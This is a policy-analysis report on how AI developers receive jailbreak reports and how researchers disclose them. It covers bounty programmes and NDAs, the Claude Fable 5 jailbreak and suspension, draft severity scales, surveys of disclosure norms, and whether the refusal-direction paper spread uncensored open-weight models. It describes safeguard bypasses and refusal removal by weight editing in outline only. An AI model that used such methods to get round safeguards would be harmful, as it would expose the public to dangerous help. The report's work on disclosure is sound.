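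## How developers receive reports and what they let researchers publish

Where a researcher can report a jailbreak depends on whose model it affects and what kind of harm it allows. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks that extract information about biological threats, but the researcher has to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic also accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks without an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) leave jailbreaks out of their vulnerability programmes.

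### The biology bounties

In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new jailbreak that works across a wide range of requests. The jailbreak must get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers and produce detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic gives accepted participants the questions and free access to the latest model with its classifiers running, and they can send in reports at any time.

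Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose almost anything else, including jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Anthropic may keep, share or publish their submissions indefinitely. It decides rewards at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric. A participant who thinks a grade is too low therefore can't show the jailbreak to an outside expert without Anthropic's permission.

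OpenAI (2026) runs a similar programme. In July it turned a temporary bounty on GPT-5.5 into an ongoing one that starts with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the NDA as covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. OpenAI (2026) put jailbreaks out of scope when it launched the bounty in March, but it may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. Researchers outside the company often can't tell whether such a fix exists.

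### Anthropic's cyber programme

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic announced a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

A researcher with two jailbreaks of the same model, one for biology and one for hacking, could therefore face nearly opposite rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government had intervened over Fable 5. Another, better reason may be that defenders can use a published account of a software attack to repair their own systems, whereas most readers can't use a correct answer about a biological weapon to fix anything. But this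 is a stronger reason to keep the answers secret than the jailbreak, and the biology NDA covers both.

The NDA also fits poorly with Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers the company's websites and other internet-facing systems. That policy asks anyone who finds a flaw in several companies' AI services to report it to each company. A participant in the biology bounty would apparently need consent to do the same with a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this legally ambiguous, and Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity by adding one sentence.

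People outside both programmes can try email. In 2024 Anthropic invited anyone with a safety concern about its models to write to its user-safety address. Rivasseau later wrote to that address but got no useful reply.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google relies on reporting tools inside its products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. One is a thumbs-down button with a few labels, such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and users receive no acknowledgement. The other is a legal form where users explain why an answer is unlawful in their country, and Google doesn't promise to act on it. Neither has room for a researcher to explain how a jailbreak works. In an older post, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google encouraged people to send detailed reports to its bug bounty programme first and treated the feedback buttons as an additional route. That advice is little help with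 flaws that the programme excludes.

SpaceXAI's bounty program directs reports of model issues to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address and got only an automated reply. A researcher whose email goes unanswered has no other official way to report the issue.

| Developer | Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Who can use it | Top reward | What the finder may publish | Source for the terms |
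|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model safety bounty | Universal, biology | Accepted applicants under NDA | $35,000 | Nothing about the jailbreak without consent | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Cyber programme | Cyber, Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Findings, after coordinating the timing | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| OpenAI | Bio bounty | Universal, biology | Accepted applicants under NDA | $50,000 | Findings fall under the NDA | OpenAI; Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
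| OpenAI | Public safety bounty | None, with possible exceptions | Anyone who applies | Case by case | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Google | Product feedback | Individual answers | Any user | None | No terms reported | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| Meta | None reported | None | Not applicable | None | Not applicable | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| SpaceXAI | Safety email address | Model issues | Anyone | None | No terms reported | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

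### The dispute over confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these arrangements leave a researcher with two bad options, keeping a finding secret indefinitely or posting it on social media. They accept the need for secrecy before a fix, but object that the agreements continue after the fix and protect the company's reputation more than the public.

Developers have good reason to keep a jailbreak prompt private even after a fix, because a small variation might get past the repaired filter and the original might still work on a competitor's model. These reasons don't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the company took to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed limits on NDAs would allow about as much secrecy as these reasons justify, and would also let researchers notify governments and other affected developers.

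They also want bounties to stay open all year. Both biology programmes already take applications on a rolling basis, so this request now applies mainly to bounties for other kinds of harm.

They suggest that developers may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could later help someone sue the company. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that it explains any particular unanswered report, and an understaffed team would also leave emails unread. In the post that Infosecurity Magazine covered, the two British agencies warned that sorting through reports could be a significant burden. A company that screens applicants reduces this burden, but it also turns away people with genuine findings.

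Like Gleave, Barton-Cooper has a professional interest in how companies treat people who test models. He wrote in a personal capacity, but he is a research manager at MATS Research, another AI safety non-profit. Five days before their essay appeared, Gleave's FAR.AI announced a public ranking of safeguards in a press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI had tried 1,500 combinations of public techniques on each of four models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

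The two models that resisted the attacks came from the two developers that pay for jailbreaks. Bounties may have helped, but a company that spends heavily on safeguards is also more likely to pay people to attack them, and four models are too few to distinguish the two explanations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a zero in the ranking means only that this search failed.

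### Disclosure policies at 264 companies

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) gives a broader view of what companies accept. The researchers took 264 companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each one's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found policies or contact pages for 168 companies, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, so their categories are probably reliable. The study appeared at the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

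Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaking, but only three companies accepted reports of it. Ten companies mentioned model extraction, which is copying a model by querying it, and nine accepted reports of it. Fourteen mentioned prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into material the model reads, and ten accepted reports of it. Companies seem more willing to accept reports of attacks on themselves and their customers than reports of customers using the model to harm others.

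Some companies excluded these flaws because they doubted the security impact was large, and some because they regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every one may be infeasible. The argument about the user's own session doesn't fit jailbreaks well, because the user is the attacker and the victim may have nothing to do with the service. It makes sense for an ordinary bounty, where the main worry is that an attacker will reach another person's account.

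Google's second argument is stronger, and it matches the company's view that such flaws need long-term work. OpenAI used to argue similarly that model safety issues were unsuitable for bounties because nobody could fix them directly, but it now pays up to $50,000 for some of them. Presumably OpenAI finds the reports useful even when it can't remove the underlying weakness, and Google might too.

A policy that welcomes AI reports can still exclude jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues class Google and Meta, along with Microsoft and Anthropic, among nine "active supporters" of AI reports. Two-thirds of the policies that mention AI offer researchers some protection from legal action, compared with 18% of those that don't, but that protection may not extend to jailbreaks.

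Only 8% of the companies that provide models had no reporting channel, so the headline figure of 36% for all the companies makes the situation look worse than it is for someone with a jailbreak to report. The data end in August 2025, before OpenAI's 2026 programmes and Anthropic's cyber programme, and the researchers couldn't examine private bounties. Eleven policies are too few to support a precise acceptance rate, but they show that refusing jailbreak reports was common.

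### The Fable 5 suspension

A severity rating helps a company decide which report to deal with first and gives it shared terms to use with governments. Software developers have the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for this purpose. There was no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to a model because of a jailbreak.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

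Anthropic calls the jailbreak minor in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration. CNAS, a US think tank, makes the episode sound more serious in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). It says that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic's timeline mentions neither point.

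Anthropic's comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, since a jailbreak adds little danger if it reveals only information that anyone could get from a weaker model. But the company had much to gain from this conclusion, and nobody can repeat the comparison without the details of the Amazon report. Techzine, a technology news site, agreed that the jailbreak was minor but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

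By 30 June, less than three weeks after the suspension, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

### How the severity ratings work

In July Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. If the first score is zero, the rating is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise if, for example, no fix is likely soon.

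The first score changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have scored high. The same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released a similar proposal, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, in November. It has four scores, each from 0 to 3. In the Business Standard article *Explained*, Kumari describes it as a first version that covers cyber jailbreaks and is open for comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on it before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

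| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Similar to the model running without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
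| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The four scores add up to a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the others count. A jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain and 3 for everything else would total 9 out of 12 by simple addition. It still would not get a serious rating, because an attacker could do the same things with existing tools, and the company would handle it through its ordinary policies. If its capability gain were also 3, it would have the highest score on every measure and rate as critical.

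Tom's Hardware calls the two proposals strikingly similar but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the second. Techzine had complained in July that Anthropic was trying to write the industry's rules and that OpenAI was missing from its list of partners. The Forum's version partly addresses that complaint because OpenAI is a founding member. But developers are still drafting the standard that others will use to judge developers' failures, and the most important score is the one Anthropic based its defence of Fable 5 on. This is less worrying if outsiders can check the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals.

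Both drafts also make part of the rating depend on what the researcher does. In Anthropic's version, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the maximum score. This is a sensible way to measure immediate danger, but a company that used the rating to set bounties or deadlines would treat a confidential report as less urgent than the same jailbreak posted online. Companies could avoid this by basing rewards on the other three scores.

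### FLARE-AI and a clearing house

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once. Staff would check the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak with outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, the researcher could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The clearing house would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each company takes to fix them.

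A shared organisation that collected jailbreak reports and published developers' repair times would save researchers from reporting the same jailbreak to several companies, and would put pressure on developers that ignore reports. It would also hold many working jailbreaks in one place, which would make it an obvious target for theft. Developers would be funding a body that publicly grades them, so its independence would depend on how they arranged the funding.

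Parts of such a system already exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to FLARE-AI, a shared reporting tool that researchers from several US universities released in July 2026. It sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process for coordinating fixes, but developers can still choose not to respond. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an information-sharing agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use it. Anthropic has promised to take part in a US government clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which an executive order of 2 June established.

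### Reporting a finding about an open-weight model

These channels offer very little to a researcher who finds a way to weaken refusal inside an open-weight model. Anthropic's biology bounty pays for getting past the classifiers on its own service, and OpenAI's pays for defeating a set challenge on its own models. A method that requires editing weights can't do either. Meta has released open-weight models, but its programme excludes jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

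The severity ratings also fit such findings poorly, because both measure a jailbreak against the tools attackers already have, including open models that no longer refuse. A new way to edit a model might score close to zero if an edited copy is already available. It would score higher if it worked on a more capable model whose safeguards had so far held, which is also when the developer would most want to know about it.

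A coordinator such as CERT/CC could be more useful than any single company's bounty, because it could pass one report to every affected developer and to the companies that host their models. Piao and colleagues recommend that businesses that build products on someone else's model either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use. With an open-weight model, the developer may also need to warn businesses that run their own copies.

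Because there is no formal channel, the researcher can publish without a company's consent, but may lose that freedom by testing whether the result carries over to a hosted model. A researcher who ran the test through Anthropic's biology bounty could need permission to publish the answer. Testing through an ordinary account would avoid the bounty's NDA, but it could break the company's terms of use.

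## Whether the field has a shared norm

Researchers share a norm about disclosure if most of them make the same choice in the same situation, cite a common expectation to explain it, and face some penalty for ignoring it, such as a rejected paper. All three conditions matter, since researchers may all release code simply because it is convenient, and a conference can publish a rule that nobody enforces.

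### What researchers do

Software security comes closest to passing the test, at least for giving notice to vendors. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 papers on security vulnerabilities with 19 on privacy violations, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. Sixteen of the security teams reported notifying everyone responsible for the flaws, and one reported notifying some of them. Two of the other six gave a reason for not doing so. One said the flaws were already fixed, and the other said the anonymity of a blockchain left nobody to contact. Only four of the privacy teams reported notifying everyone responsible, and three reported notifying some.

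The samples are small, and the search for privacy papers required the name of one of two data-protection laws, which favours studies of legal compliance. But the gap between 70% and 21% is large, and the two groups publish at many of the same conferences. Giving notice therefore seems to be a habit among researchers who look for software vulnerabilities, and privacy researchers don't necessarily share it.

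Researchers who study the security of language models seem to report giving notice even less often. For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) coded 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes language models. None of the papers declared coordinated disclosure. Forty-one did not discuss ethics, and 36% had no usable code, sometimes because a link was broken or a repository was empty.

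These figures describe a neighbouring field better than research on jailbreaks. The team searched the main archive of NLP papers for "security" combined with terms for other attacks, such as planting a hidden trigger in a model or recovering private data from it, but did not search for "jailbreak". Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024, and the sample excludes preprints, where much of the work on attacks appears. Many of the researchers tested older open models such as BERT, or small models they had trained themselves. Researchers who attack their own models have nobody to notify, so the complete absence of notice makes the field look more careless than it was. Still, some teams tested OpenAI's models and didn't mention giving notice either.

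The lack of ethics discussions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, reviewed all 1,154 papers from four top security conferences in 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%), compared with 51% in the NLP sample. Many of those 839 papers were theoretical or proposed better designs, so their authors may have had little to discuss, but the NLP sample includes defensive work too. Security researchers don't seem to write about ethics in general more often than NLP researchers, though 257 of the papers did mention disclosure.

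*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) provides more direct evidence about refusal. It surveys 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present language-model agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In nine of the papers, researchers deliberately bypassed a model's refusals, and none reported this to the developer. Three teams contacted developers about dangerous capabilities they had observed, but not about a bypass. The only team that found a new flaw in ordinary software told the vendor. This is a single case, but it fits Happe and Cito's proposed explanation that researchers treat bypassing a refusal as a by-product of getting their agent to work.

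Release practices varied more. Twenty-one teams published their source code and another six printed offensive prompts, so half of the 54 papers gave readers something they could reuse. Four teams withheld their code or restricted access for security reasons, and 23 didn't mention availability. Release was more common among the 19 preprints (68%) than among the 35 peer-reviewed papers (40%), but with so few papers, the difference could be due to chance.

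Happe and Cito also counted countermeasures. They classed a countermeasure as concrete if the researchers disclosed a flaw, restricted access for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to language models. They classed ordinary advice on securing a computer system as generic.

| Papers | Number | Concrete countermeasure | Concrete or generic countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54 | 8 (15%) | 18 (33%) |
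| All, possible misuse recognised | 31 | 7 (23%) | 16 (52%) |
| Code or prompts released | 27 | 4 (15%) | 11 (41%) |
| Released, possible misuse recognised | 19 | 4 (21%) | 11 (58%) |
| Code and prompts not released | 27 | 4 (15%) | 7 (26%) |
| Not released, possible misuse recognised | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |

(The original table has 17 in the top right cell, but the subgroups add up to 18, which also matches the printed 33%.)

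Thirty-one teams recognised that someone could misuse their work, but 24 of them reported nothing specific to prevent it. Teams that released their tools reported precautions more often than teams that didn't (41% to 26%), but only because they gave more generic advice. The two groups reported concrete countermeasures at equal rates, though the only one in the unreleased group was the decision to withhold.

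None of these surveys sampled refusal research. The twelve refusal papers compared earlier also followed no single practice. The available evidence suggests that researchers commonly give notice of software flaws but do not commonly do so for ways around a model's safeguards.

### The expectations authors cite

Authors who disagree about whether their work could cause harm can't easily share an expectation about reducing it. In the NLP sample, 37% of papers mentioned possible misuse. Some teams thought nobody could misuse a defence, while another warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

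Many papers share the term "responsible disclosure", but it can mean reporting privately, describing a method only in outline, or publishing it. In an FAQ about an earlier release, MLCommons, the consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues, used different wording and said it kept its attack prompts private "following cybersecurity norms".

The usual norm in cybersecurity is coordinated disclosure, which ends with publication of the details. Lent and colleagues include working code in that norm, because attackers will make time to rebuild an attack from a paper and busy defenders may not. They add that security researchers have largely rejected relying on secrecy for protection. Researchers may still have good reasons to keep a benchmark's prompts private indefinitely, but the norm for ordinary vulnerability disclosure isn't one of them.

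Written advice is becoming more specific. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting affected organisations 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. For open-weight models, they suggest at least trying to alert the developer or the hosting site, for example by opening an issue on the model's page. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, a Canadian government department, tells evaluators to document their methods but withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine the evaluation.

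None of this advice is binding. *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), written by experts in software security, machine learning, law and policy, calls the norms for reporting AI flaws "seriously underdeveloped". Any expectation that authors notify developers will remain weak while some developers have no suitable channel for receiving reports.

### What conferences require

Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences, and all six reserve the right to reject papers that handle ethics badly.

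| Conference | Separate ethics section | Steps to reduce harm | Discussion of misuse | Coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional or encouraged | Not specified | Conditional or encouraged |
| ACM CCS | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged |
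| NDSS | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged | Not specified | Conditional or encouraged |
| IEEE EuroS&P | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| ACM AsiaCCS | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

USENIX Security has the most demanding rules. Authors must identify everyone the research could affect, weigh the harms and benefits, and explain why they went ahead. They must also reduce the risks they find or list the ones that remain. IEEE S&P also requires an ethics section but lets authors decide more of what goes in it.

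The disclosure rules apply when researchers find a vulnerability, and it isn't obvious that a jailbreak is one. Happe and Cito think researchers should report bypassed safeguards to the model's developer, but their proposed checklist lists this as an addition to vulnerability disclosure. An author could reasonably read the existing rules as covering only ordinary software flaws, especially since several developers exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes.

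Custom seems to matter more than these rules. Koch and colleagues read the calls for papers of ten security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026 and found that most contained no specific disclosure requirement, even though most of the security teams they sampled reported giving notice. The rules also don't always become stricter. From 2022 to 2025, EuroS&P told authors to follow responsible disclosure practices, but its shorter 2026 text no longer mentions them.

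Machine-learning conferences have paid more attention to general ethics and reproducibility. In 2025, NeurIPS required authors to complete a checklist that covered social impact, access to code and data, and safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. The checklist had no question about notifying a developer. ICLR encouraged an ethics statement but didn't require one. Conferences run by ACL, the main NLP association, use a responsible-research checklist that includes a question about potential risks. Lent and colleagues note that authors at major NLP venues must also follow the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional body for computing, but that the code can't settle every case. A team with a jailbreak paper could often submit it to either a security or a machine-learning conference, so strict rules at USENIX Security may lead some teams to submit elsewhere.

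It is also unclear how often conferences enforce their rules, and none of the surveys counts rejections for failing to notify a developer. The best-known case in security concerned researchers who tried to slip flawed code into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without its developers' consent. They withdrew their paper after IEEE S&P had accepted it. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the criticism helped bring about ethics committees at leading security conferences. The case shows that researchers can face consequences for unethical work, but their offence was experimenting on people without consent, not failing to report a flaw. Sri Ramulu and colleagues also note that conferences sometimes publish a paper and record their ethical concerns alongside it.

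These rules don't apply to preprints, at least at first. Yet in the survey of hacking agents, preprints were about one and a half times as likely as reviewed papers to discuss ethics. The difference could again be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that peer review made authors more careful.

Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, and only 37% had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P now require. The new rules will probably raise that share. Happe and Cito doubt the rules will change much else, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing possible harm without doing anything to prevent it. A requirement for jailbreak papers to state whether and when the developer received notice would be short and easy to check.

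### Open artefacts and withheld attacks

Rules that encourage authors to release their artefacts can conflict with rules that tell them to prevent misuse. Conferences usually deal with this by letting authors explain exceptions. In 2025, NeurIPS let authors answer "no" to its question about open code and data if they justified the answer. Since 2025, USENIX Security has expected authors to share their artefacts by default and to explain why they withhold anything. Lent and colleagues give similar advice for NLP, adding that authors who think their code is too dangerous to release should consider whether to publish the paper at all.

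These exceptions depend heavily on the authors' account. Reviewers can judge whether an explanation sounds reasonable, but they may not be able to tell whether the withheld code is dangerous or just untidy. They also have little reason to object when authors release too much, since open code makes a paper easier to check. This probably makes authors more likely to release their code, unless they have a personal or commercial reason to withhold it.

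Maple and colleagues set out a fuller alternative in October 2026. Besides the attack prompts, they withhold the identity of the specific attacks, the code, and the models and instructions that make up their automated judge. They do this to prevent misuse, but also because scores would rise without the models becoming any safer if developers could train on the prompts or tune their models to the judge. The second reason applies much less to a paper that reports a single jailbreak than to a benchmark that people will use repeatedly.

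The MLCommons team considered the worst realistic harm from each kind of material, including whether attackers mainly lack information or physical resources. It expects to publish individual models' results on child sexual exploitation once they are accurate enough, although this is the one category whose content has no lawful purpose, because child-safety experts advised that the results would help organisations that respond to such abuse. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects to publish only results averaged across models. The sensitivity of a subject therefore doesn't by itself determine how much to disclose about it.

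Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions. So far, one of the consortium's member organisations has reviewed the attack code under this arrangement. That is better than no review, but an outside review would have been more convincing. It is also more necessary because the automated judge made many mistakes, labelling 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe. Publishing those error rates was a good decision because it shows readers how far to trust the scores without helping attackers.

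This is still one organisation's policy. It could have wider influence through ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard to which MLCommons has contributed advice on disclosure. If the standard included that approach, authors would have a common text to cite, although conferences would still have to decide whether to enforce it.

### Why security and machine learning have different habits

Security researchers assume that somebody will exploit any flaw left unfixed. Koch and colleagues argue that this assumption is enough to justify warning the vendor in advance, without proof that each new flaw will cause harm. Experience supports the assumption. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. People who find flaws also gain money and prestige from bug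 bounties and public rankings.

NLP researchers developed their ethics around other problems, such as low pay for the people who label data, social bias and misinformation. A private report to one company would do little about most of these. The field also rewards experiments on many models. Researchers with enough computing power can easily run the same test on ten more models, but writing to ten more developers and answering their questions takes a lot of work. Lent and colleagues suggest that this is one reason notifying developers hasn't become common practice.

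By custom in security research, people can probe software on their own computers without the vendor's consent, but they generally need permission to test someone else's servers. By that standard, anyone can take apart a downloaded model without asking its developer. They may still have reason to notify the developer, as security researchers routinely do when they find flaws in software they run themselves.

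There may also be good reasons for the difference. Koch and colleagues argue against applying security's disclosure rules unchanged to privacy research, because a breach of privacy law doesn't always harm anyone and it can be hard to decide whom to tell. Refusal researchers could make a similar argument about a method that works only on open-weight models, or a jailbreak that produces nothing dangerous. The argument would fail for a reliable jailbreak that gets dangerous help from a hosted model, because the harm is clear and one company can act.

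A duty to give notice could also have side effects. Koch and colleagues worry that companies would take less care with privacy if they expected researchers to report every problem, and that reviewers would favour studies that lead to successful reports over more original work. Both risks seem real for jailbreaks, since developers already get a good deal of free testing. But they are stronger reasons not to judge papers by a developer's response than not to notify the developer.

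### Whether every jailbreak needs a paper

In a 2025 post called *Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper*, Javier Rando, who studies the security of language models, argued that many jailbreak papers add little because researchers keep returning to known weaknesses and competing for better results. He wanted them to look for new kinds of vulnerability instead.

If Rando is right, many authors could avoid the disclosure problem by choosing a different project. A paper on another way to reword a harmful request gives attackers one more option and may teach developers very little. An author who has already found such a jailbreak could send it to the developer without writing a paper. But a private email doesn't count as a publication, which probably explains some of the papers Rando objects to.

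The case for continued testing is that models change, and an old attack may work on a new one. When Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models using only known techniques, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11% without an attack to 19% with one. For violent crime it rose from under 2% to nearly 17%. The judge's errors make these figures imprecise, and three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Even so, anyone choosing a model would want to know that it may refuse a plain request but comply with a disguised one. The team learned this without inventing a jailbreak or publishing a prompt, so such testing is compatible with Rando's advice.

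The difficult cases are papers that combine familiar techniques into attacks nobody has reported, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did with their automated system. Reviewers might disagree about whether such a paper reveals a new vulnerability or only achieves a slightly higher score. By the time they discuss it, the authors have often posted the paper online.

Many jailbreak researchers could follow Rando's advice without any survey of published papers showing it. Sri Ramulu and colleagues point out that their data can't include work that people abandoned or never published for ethical reasons.

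## Whether disclosure choices changed what attackers could use

A publication helps attackers if it makes an attack cheaper, quicker or possible for less skilled people, and if they wouldn't have got the same help elsewhere at about the same time. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the paper, so any answer has to rely on what people could do beforehand and what changed afterwards. The 2024 refusal-direction paper is the best case to examine because Arditi and colleagues discussed its risk in public, one of them later changed his mind about part of it, and several groups have counted the altered models that followed.

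### What attackers had before the paper

People were already sharing open-weight models with weakened refusal before the refusal-direction result was public. They call these models "uncensored" whatever the method, and abliterated models are one kind. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, came out in January 2024, about three months before the forum preview of that result. The researchers found two projects running on an uncensored model that anyone could download from Hugging Face, and another service using an uncensored version of Llama 2 from the same site. Two older OpenAI models, available to outsiders only as a hosted service, were better than either uncensored model at writing malicious code and phishing emails.

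Upload dates also show that uncensored models were spreading before the paper. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, collected 8,608 Hugging Face repositories (pages that hold files, usually for one model) whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened a model's safeguards. Growth first accelerated in mid-2023, around the release of Llama 2, and was fastest in the second half of 2024. Sokhansanj links both periods of growth to releases of new open models, which gave people more models to alter, though the timing of the second is also consistent with an effect of the paper, which appeared in June 2024.

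The method also had predecessors, and researchers argued about them in the comments under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the forum preview from April 2024. Andy Zou, whose team had introduced representation engineering more than six months earlier, said that his paper already showed the same thing and that a notebook in his team's code repository could jailbreak a model. Arditi replied that his group hadn't known about the notebook, which covered one prompt on one model, and that Zou's paper didn't report getting around refusal. He said his group had tried a similar approach but couldn't make it work consistently while keeping the answers coherent. Zou's side maintained that their models had stayed coherent. Another researcher mentioned her own earlier forum post, which included a version that damaged the model too much to be useful.

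The dispute was about credit, and a related-work section added to the preview settled part of it. The dispute also bears on the risk of publishing. If several people had come this close by early 2024, somebody would probably have produced a reliable version within months. But an attacker needs a method that works on the model at hand, and the 2024 group had tested theirs on many models. An unreliable demonstration on one prompt is much less useful to an attacker, even if it contains the main idea.

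### What the supervising author expected

Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, recalls in a comment written between September 2025 and April 2026 that the group discussed whether to publish. He recalls thinking it was clearly fine, because anyone who cared enough could already fine-tune a model cheaply, and with open models, one such person could supply everybody else.

He writes that he "was wrong on that one" because there turned out to be real demand. He guesses that people adopted the method because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because others wrote good libraries and tutorials for it. He thinks this mattered especially to open-source hobbyists with few resources. He still believes that jailbroken open models would have existed without the paper, that it made no big difference to their availability, and that its main effect was on research.

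Nanda has an interest in concluding that his paper did little harm, though he volunteered the mistake. His prediction was also less pessimistic about the method's usefulness than some of the replies in 2024. One commenter doubted that anyone who compared all the ways of removing refusal would choose this one over careful fine-tuning. Someone replied that fine-tuning could be troublesome and expensive. Nanda thought the new method might suit people with little memory or computing power, but at the time he was willing to call it a bit worse than fine-tuning.

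Another commenter had noticed that people were impressed by a jailbroken version of Llama 3, which would be odd if they already had something better. Nanda gave a more specific example, Simon Lermen, who had co-written the 2023 papers on removing safeguards by fine-tuning. Lermen knew how to fine-tune the largest Llama 3 model then available, but he chose to use the new method on it instead, with Arditi's help, to produce data for safety research.

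Most people who upload altered models probably care more about how easy a method is to use than about whether it gives the best result, which was the sceptics' question. A slightly worse but easier method could therefore still become the most popular.

Nanda's original argument is also incomplete because, although one determined person is enough to produce an uncensored copy of one model, somebody has to repeat the work for each new release. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) describes an account that used a packaged tool to alter models from 72 families in 79 days. An easier method can therefore change how quickly uncensored copies appear and how many models have them, even if a few copies would have existed anyway.

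### Separating the finding from the code

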